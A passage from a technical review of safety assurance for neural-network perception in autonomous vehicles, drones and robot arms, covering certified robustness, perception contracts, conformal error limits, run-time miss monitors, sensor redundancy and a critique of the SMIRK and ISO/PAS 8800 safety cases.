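Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. The explanation is unconvincing, because they drove the car in the full-strength conditions and have not yet driven it at the intermediate strengths. The average may instead have hidden large errors on particular bends. The images also come from fixed places along the route, so the proof doesn't cover what the camera sees once the car has drifted away from those places.

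The blend is also only a rough model of weather. Suppose fog limits visibility to 50 metres. By the standard fog formula, a person 45 metres away would keep 26% of their contrast in fog half as dense, but they keep 53% in an equal blend of the clear and foggy images. Similarly, a blend of day and night shows faint headlight beams on a sunlit road, unlike a real scene at dusk. Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog, but their network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, even though the images were fairly similar. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

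### Camera and lidar together

When a vehicle ahead turns, both the camera image and the pattern of lidar points change. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified detectors that use both sensors against such changes. They extended median smoothing by giving each sensor its own noise level. One number then describes the total change:

total change = √((image change / image noise)² + (lidar change / lidar noise)²)

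This number replaces ε/σ in the formula for median smoothing. If each ratio is 1, the total is 1.4, and the limits on the output widen from the 16th and 84th percentiles to the 8th and 92nd.

Huang and colleagues covered rotations of up to 30 degrees either way in steps of 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 noisy copies per step, or 600,000 in total. They also covered distances from 10 to 15 metres. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes for which they could guarantee a confidence score of at least 0.8 ("found") or an IoU of at least 0.5 ("well placed"):

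| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: found | Rotation: well placed | Distance: found | Distance: well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs was the only detector with some success in every column, so a second sensor can help. But FocalsConv also uses both sensors and did worse on distance than the camera alone, so how a detector combines its sensors matters. SECOND's zeros are partly due to the wide range of angles. Huang and colleagues could guarantee a well-placed box in every scene for rotations of up to 20 degrees.

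The guarantee has 95% confidence and assumes that, within a small enough step, the image and lidar points never change by more than they do at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. A program can rotate a car with one parameter because the car is rigid. Describing a pedestrian who turns would take many more parameters, because their arms, legs and clothes also move.

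### Perception contracts

Even a proof about each individual image would not show that the vehicle is safe, because errors can build up from one image to the next. If a drone misjudges its distance from a person, it flies to the wrong place and takes its next image from there. Closed-loop verification covers the whole cycle of camera, network, controller and movement. Doing it directly would require a mathematical model of every image the camera could take.

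A perception contract avoids this by dividing the problem into two parts. For each true situation x, such as a person 2 metres ahead, the contract M(x) lists the outputs that the network may give. The engineer then has to show two things:

- Conformance: the network's output is always in M(x), in all the conditions that the contract covers.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whatever outputs in M(x) its controller receives.

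The correctness part involves no images, so engineers can prove it with established methods from control theory. For example, the drone that flies at 2 m/s has to start reacting 2 metres from a stationary person. If the contract allows distance estimates to be wrong by up to 20%, the drone can be set to brake when its estimate falls to 2.4 metres. At a true distance of 2 metres, the estimate is at most 2.4 metres, so the drone reacts in time. However, it may brake earlier than necessary, when the person is still 3 metres away. A missed detection gives no estimate, so the contract must either rule out misses or require the drone to slow down when it has no estimate.

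Conformance is harder to establish. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, estimate it by sampling. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at least:

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

An engineer needs about 15,000 samples to keep the second term below one percentage point with 95% confidence. Even if the true share of conforming outputs were 99%, it would not satisfy the safety proof, which assumes that every output conforms. At 18 frames a second, 1% of frames is about one every six seconds.

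Li and colleagues studied an aircraft landing by camera and a simulated drone flying through gates. If the safety proof fails, their program narrows the range of conditions and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample. For example, it can identify low sun as a possible danger. This is useful even without a perfect guarantee, because the engineer can exclude low sun from the operational design domain.

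A contract's error limit can also vary. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022), the limit depends on where one drone is relative to another. The researchers measured errors at 10,000 simulated positions, 2 to 20 metres apart, and made a separate contract for each of five fog levels. Separate contracts give tighter limits, but using them requires knowing how thick the fog is.

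*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes an inverse contract for a real drone that used its camera to find a landing pad. The contract turns each position estimate into a set of possible true positions. The main source of error was that the camera and the motion-tracking system took their measurements at different moments, which an engineer who studied only the network would have overlooked.

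*VISION-SLS* (2026) shows how much a controller can gain by allowing for errors. Its planner calculates a tube around the planned path that contains every position the drone could reach, given limits on perception errors and flight disturbances, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. In simulated flights with an onboard colour camera, the drone succeeded in every trial without breaking a safety limit. A planner that ignored the error limits succeeded in 29% of trials, although its planned paths were also free of collisions.

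### Correcting the estimate while driving

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a reversed contract while the car is moving. For each estimate, their software produces a set of possible true situations and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. If the detector estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away but the set runs from 14 to 23 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 14 metres.

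They tested this in CARLA with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from another car. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the YOLOv8n detector and a lane-finding network, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average driving time by 2.8%.

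Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 remaining failures, the true situation was sometimes outside the set. They had trained the software that produces the set on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. On new data, the set contained the truth 91.2% of the time, but the proof of safety assumes 100%. With the same detector and correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6, so an engineer can't assess the correction separately from the controller.

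The method also requires that one situation be clearly the most dangerous. For braking, this is the nearest possible position, because a car that brakes early enough for that position also does so for the others. But if the car might be too far left or too far right, there is no single worst case for steering, because correcting one error makes the other worse.

### Error limits from calibration data

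Conformal prediction gives an error limit that holds with a chosen probability. Unlike a verifier, it doesn't analyse the network's weights, so it works for a detector of any size. Suppose a developer records 99 approaches to different people, notes the largest distance error in each, and takes the 95th smallest of these errors as the limit. If the next approach is similar to the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so the chance that it exceeds the limit is at most 5%.

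Counting each approach once matters because a 95% limit for single images would still allow errors above the limit in one image out of 20, or more than twice a second at 48 frames per second. A limit on the largest error in an approach covers all its images, so the developer can use it in a perception contract. The vehicle is safe in at least 95% of approaches, provided the controller is safe for every error within the limit.

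Conformal prediction with n examples can't guarantee a failure probability below 1/(n + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a drone that uses a camera to fly through a gate. The researchers fitted the system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, and its miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. But with 30 unsafe flights, that limit can't be lower than about 3%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 unsafe examples.

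The guarantee also requires the new data to come from the same conditions as the calibration data. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) meets this requirement by design. The researchers moved a robot's camera by random amounts of up to 1 mm and 1 degree in each direction, and drew the calibration and test positions in the same way. Conditions on the road are not drawn at random, so they cannot be matched to the calibration data in this way.

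A conformal limit that a developer calibrated by day could fail at night, just as Taylor and colleagues' daytime confidence threshold did. New clothing, a different city or a software update can also make the limit fail. The developer can even cause the failure by using the new limit to let a drone fly closer to people, because the drone then takes images unlike those in the calibration data.

The limit can also fail for a particular group when conditions stay the same, because it holds only on average. If 1% of people wear reflective workwear, a 95% guarantee can hold even though the error exceeds the limit for all of them. A separate limit for that group would solve this, but the developer would need enough recorded approaches to people in such clothing.

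Adaptive methods respond to changing conditions by widening the limit after large errors and narrowing it after small ones. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines such a method with a control barrier function, a rule that blocks commands that would take the vehicle out of its safe region. Adaptive methods usually guarantee only the average error rate over a long period, so they may not protect the first people a car meets after dark. They also depend on measuring each error afterwards. A car can check an early distance estimate against a better one from closer up, but if it never detects a person, it records no error, so the miss does not widen the limit.

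## Run-time safeguards and the safety case

A detector that misses a person sends no warning to the rest of the vehicle. A run-time monitor checks the detector's output during operation and triggers a safe response, such as slowing down, when that output looks unreliable. The monitor has no access to people's true positions, so it has to infer a miss from indirect signs, such as an unusual image or an object that vanishes between frames.

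A monitor can accept an image in which the detector missed someone, or raise an alarm when the detector was right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision-based landing, defines a monitor's residual hazard as the share of dangerous images it accepts, and its availability cost as the share of safe images it rejects. A monitor that rejects every image has no residual hazard, but it also keeps the vehicle from moving.

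### Checks for unfamiliar images

One approach is to look for images unlike the training data. For example, a program can store the network's internal values for the training images and raise an alarm when a new image's values are far from all of them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this and two similar checks on a YOLOv8 detector, using the people in COCO's everyday photographs. They set each check to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

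Without any check, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the three checks accepted, it found 65.1 to 65.5%, so the checks barely helped. Detectors often miss people who are small or partly hidden, and images of them can look entirely familiar.

Their own monitor learned from images in which the detector had missed someone and images in which it hadn't. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network, and raises an alarm when the two disagree. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. The gain was smaller on images of rain, snow and fog, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

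The higher figure leaves out everyone in the rejected images, so the detector doesn't find more people than before. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowds, since an image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person in it. If so, a car in a city centre would get alarms much of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but running DINO as well as the detector takes significant extra computation. They suggest checking only some frames. At 50 km/h, a car that checked every tenth frame at 30 frames per second would travel 4.6 metres between checks.

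### Consistency over frames

A tracker can raise an alarm when a person disappears from the detector's output but should still be in view. It cannot do this for a person the detector never found.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, look for misses in the detector's internal values over four successive frames, half a second apart. Their monitor watches a lidar detector and predicts whether it has missed any road user within 50 metres, in a corridor 11 metres wide ahead of the car. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss. The published rates give these results:

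| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Good frames it flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Random alarms would be right 15% of the time, so at the strictest setting the monitor is only slightly better than chance. A single-frame version flagged 82% of good frames at that setting, so the extra frames helped a little. Using the detector's own confidence was worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top confidence score.

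The part that compares frames takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so speed is not the obstacle. The monitor was almost as good at predicting misses 1.5 seconds ahead, but Yatbaz and colleagues point out that this may be partly because some misses had already begun and continued.

Some networks output a steering command instead of boxes, so a tracker has nothing to follow. For these networks, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*) use recent camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will stay safe over the next frames, and correct that probability with conformal prediction. They tested the method in simulation and on small model cars racing around a track. Over long periods, a calibrated probability was easier to predict than a safe-or-unsafe label. The probability also lets the vehicle slow down in proportion to the risk.

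### A second sensor

A thermal camera measures heat, so darkness and dark clothing have little effect on it, though a person stands out less against a hot road. Radar measures distance and speed directly but gives little information about shape. Either can detect people an ordinary camera misses at night, but neither can reliably detect a child behind a parked SUV.

This shared weakness greatly reduces the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose a camera detector misses 5% of people and a thermal detector misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.5% of cases. Now suppose that 4% of people are mostly hidden and that each detector misses 80% of them. To keep the same totals, the camera detector must miss 1.9% of everyone else and the thermal detector 7.1%. The share of people whom both miss is then:

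0.04 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.019 × 0.071 = 0.027, or 2.7%

This is more than five times the figure expected if the two detectors' misses were independent. The thermal detector caught less than half of what the camera missed, although the expected share was 90%, based on the miss rate measured for the thermal detector alone.

A developer should therefore measure the second detector's miss rate on the people whom the first one missed. If the thermal detector found all of 50 such people, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 6% on its miss rate for them, and about 0.3% on the combined miss rate. A test would need about 1,000 people to include 50 whom the first detector misses.

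The result also depends on how the software combines the sensors. Letting either sensor trigger braking reduces misses but increases false alarms. Requiring both to agree, as SMIRK does, has the opposite effect. In the example, a car that required agreement would fail to brake for 14.5% of people if the sensors' misses were independent.

A second channel can also be a different program that uses the same sensor. Kurzidem and colleagues run a conventional motion-detection program alongside the neural network that stops their robot arm. The program doesn't have to recognize a person, so it may detect someone in a fire-protection suit whom the network misses. But it may miss a person who hardly moves while crouching to tie a shoe, and a failed camera would affect both programs. Passing goods vehicles also set off a motion detector, although the arm is meant to keep working near them. Kurzidem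 and colleagues left testing this safeguard to a later round of development.

### Acting on an alarm

In a few studies, researchers have connected the monitor to the brakes. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored UniAD, a network that plans a car's path directly from sensor data. Braking the car to a standstill when the monitor predicted a collision reduced the collision rate in simulated scenarios from 63.9% to 23.7%.

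The scenarios were dangerous by design, and about half of the samples led to a collision. At a setting that detected half of the collisions, 95% of the alarms were correct, so the monitor flagged 2.7% of the safe samples. If only one sample in 1,000 led to a collision, as might happen in ordinary driving, only about 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms are tolerable in robot-arm tasks. One monitor caught 88% of failures but had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, and acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if that rate were below about 1%. A car can accept more false alarms because missing a pedestrian is far worse than spoiling a robot's task, but the limit must still be based on the harm that the car's response to a false alarm can do.

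A milder response does less harm if the alarm is false. If a car slows from 60 to 30 km/h, its braking distance falls from 18 to 4.5 metres with Euro NCAP's braking value. Slowing suits a monitor like the one Yatbaz and colleagues built, because its alarm doesn't give the missed object's position. Full braking is better suited to a confirmed obstacle in the car's path. A driver-assistance system can also leave the decision to the driver, but a driverless car needs its own safe response.

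### Hovering, landing and the drone's budget

A drone has no response as simple as stopping a car. Hovering drains the battery, and a drone that holds its position by camera may drift if the camera is the problem. If the drone lands, it can come down on someone. A descent from 20 metres at 1 metre per second takes 20 seconds, in which a person walking at 5 km/h covers 28 metres. The drone therefore has to keep checking the ground as it descends, perhaps with the same detector that caused the alarm.

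Switching off the motors is acceptable only for the smallest drones. Ignoring air resistance, a 1-kilogram drone that falls 10 metres hits with about 98 joules, while a 27-gram nano-drone that falls 2 metres hits with about half a joule.

A larger drone could stop and back away along the path it has just flown, where it recently had a clear view. It could then hover while the alarm lasts and land in an area the operator has fenced off. This works only if the drone keeps enough battery to reach that area, so the developer has to set the reserve before the flight.

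Most of the monitors above are too big for a nano-drone. DINO has 86 million weights, which would take 86 MB in 8-bit form, more than ten times the memory on the GAP8 board. The better of the two main versions of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor has roughly 0.4 million weights, judging by its layer sizes, which would fill most of the chip's 512 kB of memory. A drone's network has fewer channels to summarise, so a monitor of the same design could be much smaller.

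A tiny laser range sensor may be a better use of the weight and power. It measures the distance to whatever is ahead, so the drone can stop without recognizing a person. But it has a short range and a narrow view, and a drone following someone still needs the camera to tell that person from a wall.

### A complete safety case: SMIRK

SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, is a research demonstrator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. It is valuable because they published the whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code, images and test records. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS requires 34 documents covering the scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

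The main claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. That domain restricts road, light and traffic conditions, and allows only an upright pedestrian who moves in a straight line at a constant speed of up to 15 km/h. A workshop identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. The developers took most of their numerical limits from earlier work, including that of Gauerhof and colleagues.

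All the images came from a simulator with eight human figures. The developers trained the detector, a small YOLOv5 network, on two men and a woman in casual or office clothes. Engineers from another company ran the final test, which used a different woman, a child and a construction worker. Keeping each figure in only one data set is good practice because it prevents the detector from scoring well by memorizing a figure.

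The supervisor for unfamiliar inputs is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data. The developers first gave it the whole image, but a cone or cube changed too little to stand out, so they gave it only the contents of the detector's bounding box. They switched it off for objects within 10 metres of the car, where its results were unreliable. Once the supervisor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the approach.

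The final test had 208,884 images:

| Measure | Written limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| People missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per 1,000 images, within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false boxes, so the safety case depends on the supervisor. But the supervisor can only remove detections, so it also increases misses. It raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker, from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child. Most of the child's misses were beyond 80 metres.

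All of the added misses were within 50 metres of the car. The worker appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so the supervisor raised his miss rate there to about 9%, above the 7% limit. The developers checked that children, whom they considered the most difficult group, still met the limits, but they didn't check the worker. The supervisor was working as designed, because nobody in the training images looked like the worker. ADAC's tests found that real cars also had trouble detecting people in workwear, though the tests can't show whether the cause was the same.

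The detector also fails the limit on successive misses, which is 1% as written. The result was 2.3%, but the developers compared it with a limit of 3% and counted it as a pass. If the same number of misses had been independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would have had two or more, so the misses were clustered.

The developers then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, and repeated them with small random changes. They chose the pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK always braked for pedestrians and never for shapes. The detector took at most 52 milliseconds. However, the 26 runs with shapes are compatible with a true false-braking rate of up to 11%, even if the runs were independent.

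The car running SMIRK still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original scenarios. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and barely slowed before hitting them. With immediate braking at Euro NCAP's deceleration value, the car would have slowed to about 15 km/h by then, so a reviewer should ask why it didn't. The run counted as a pass because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

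Several claims in the safety case rest on judgement. The developers assumed that the driver would usually brake if SMIRK didn't, and that the simulator was realistic enough. They gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes a simpler one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The largest assumption is that three human figures can represent everyone, because the 208,884 images include many positions and distances but very few appearances.

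Calculating a crash rate still requires judgement. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* calculates one for a car that may fail to detect a stopped car ahead, assuming one stopped car every 500 metres and a crash after every hazardous perception failure. The developer chooses the acceptable rate, and a safety expert reviews the remaining margin. The calculation also leaves out two kinds of conditions outside the operational design domain, so it holds only if the car stays out of them.

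SMIRK's original safety case covers only single pedestrians, so its evidence does not apply to the groups of pedestrians that Gu and colleagues have since added to SMIRK's images.

### Two examples based on ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the developer, so worked examples are useful. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, gives an example for a traffic sign detector rather than a pedestrian detector. Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer used the ISO/PAS 8800 development cycle for their robot arm because they found no equivalent for industrial machines.

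| | BSI | Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|
| Object to detect | Stop sign | Person near a robot arm |
| Safety requirement | Found in 95% of frames within 80 m | Fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours |
| Main measure | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Miss rate |
| Main result | Met up to a haze level of 0.5 | 25.2% of people missed on a difficult test set |
| Work remaining | Further development rounds, operation | Testing the safeguards, operation |

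The BSI example shows how each requirement leads to data, tests and a claim in the argument. Its weakest step is the one from the 95% requirement to average precision. A detector that found exactly 90% of signs and drew no false boxes would have an average precision of 0.90, so it would pass the test but fail the safety requirement. Hawkins says that the developer has to justify the threshold, but the example doesn't include the calculation.

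The evidence on fog has a similar gap. Hawkins cites DeepCert, a tool published for image classifiers, but the component is a YOLO detector. A proof that a classifier keeps its label in haze would not show that a detector still finds the sign and places the box correctly. The detector's result is a curve of average precision against haze, which appears to come from tests on altered images. The developer would also have to convert a haze level of 0.5 into metres of visibility before using it to limit where the car may drive.

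The Fraunhofer example is less complete than BSI's but shows what to do when the evidence is unfavorable. Kurzidem and colleagues report the high miss rate, then sort the causes into hidden people, unusual poses and unexpected clothing. As safeguards, they choose extra camera angles for hidden people and motion detection for unusual poses. They also allow for renegotiating the requirement if no safeguard is good enough. A developer of a pedestrian detector could combine BSI's links between requirements and evidence with Fraunhofer's direct count of misses.

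### Retesting after an update

Neither example covers what happens after deployment, when the developer will probably retrain the network. A better average score is not enough to approve the new version. Suppose the old version missed 40 of 1,000 people and the new one misses 30. If the old version found 12 of those 30, and all 12 wear reflective workwear, the update has created a new hazard. The developer should therefore compare the versions person by person and repeat the test for every slice.

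Retraining also affects the safeguards. The monitors by Zimmermann and colleagues and by Yatbaz and colleagues read the internal values of one fixed detector. After retraining, those values have different meanings, so the developer has to retrain and retest the monitor. The developer also has to recalibrate the confidence threshold, the ranges for 8-bit conversion and any conformal limits. A formal proof applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed.

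The test images become less useful each time developers use them to choose between versions, because they end up favouring versions that happen to suit those images. They need a separate set that they open only for the final approval and replace now and then. A new camera, lens or windscreen changes the images the detector receives, so the system needs retesting even if the software stays the same.

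Before switching to a new version, a developer can run it in the background on vehicles that the old version still controls. Images where the two versions' detections differ are good candidates for labeling. This method can't reveal a person whom both versions miss, so it doesn't replace tests where the people present are already known.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask for the underlying counts as well as the developer's percentages. For example, the construction worker's miss rate can be found only by combining several of SMIRK's published results.

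| Possible break in the argument | What to ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement has no link to the hazard | The calculation from speed and braking distance to range, miss limit and test metric | An average precision of 0.90 that allows more misses than the safety requirement |
| The test uses a looser limit than the requirement | The written limit next to the measured value | SMIRK's 1% limit on successive misses, tested as 3% |
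| The test data are not independent | Numbers of different people, places and days, and proof that none were in the training data | SMIRK's 208,884 images of only three human figures and a few shapes |
| An average hides a group | Misses for each group at the required range, with every safeguard switched on | SMIRK's construction worker |
| Two channels fail on the same people | The second channel's miss rate on people whom the first one missed | A camera and a thermal sensor with the same hidden child |
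| The proof covers a different model | The exact weights, number format, post-processing and image changes in the proof | A 32-bit proof for a drone that runs an 8-bit network |
| The monitor's alarm has no safe response | False alarms per hour, total delay and tests of the response itself | A drone that lands without checking the ground |
| The evidence is older than the software | A version number on every result, and a list of tests repeated since the last change | A monitor that the developer trained on the previous detector |
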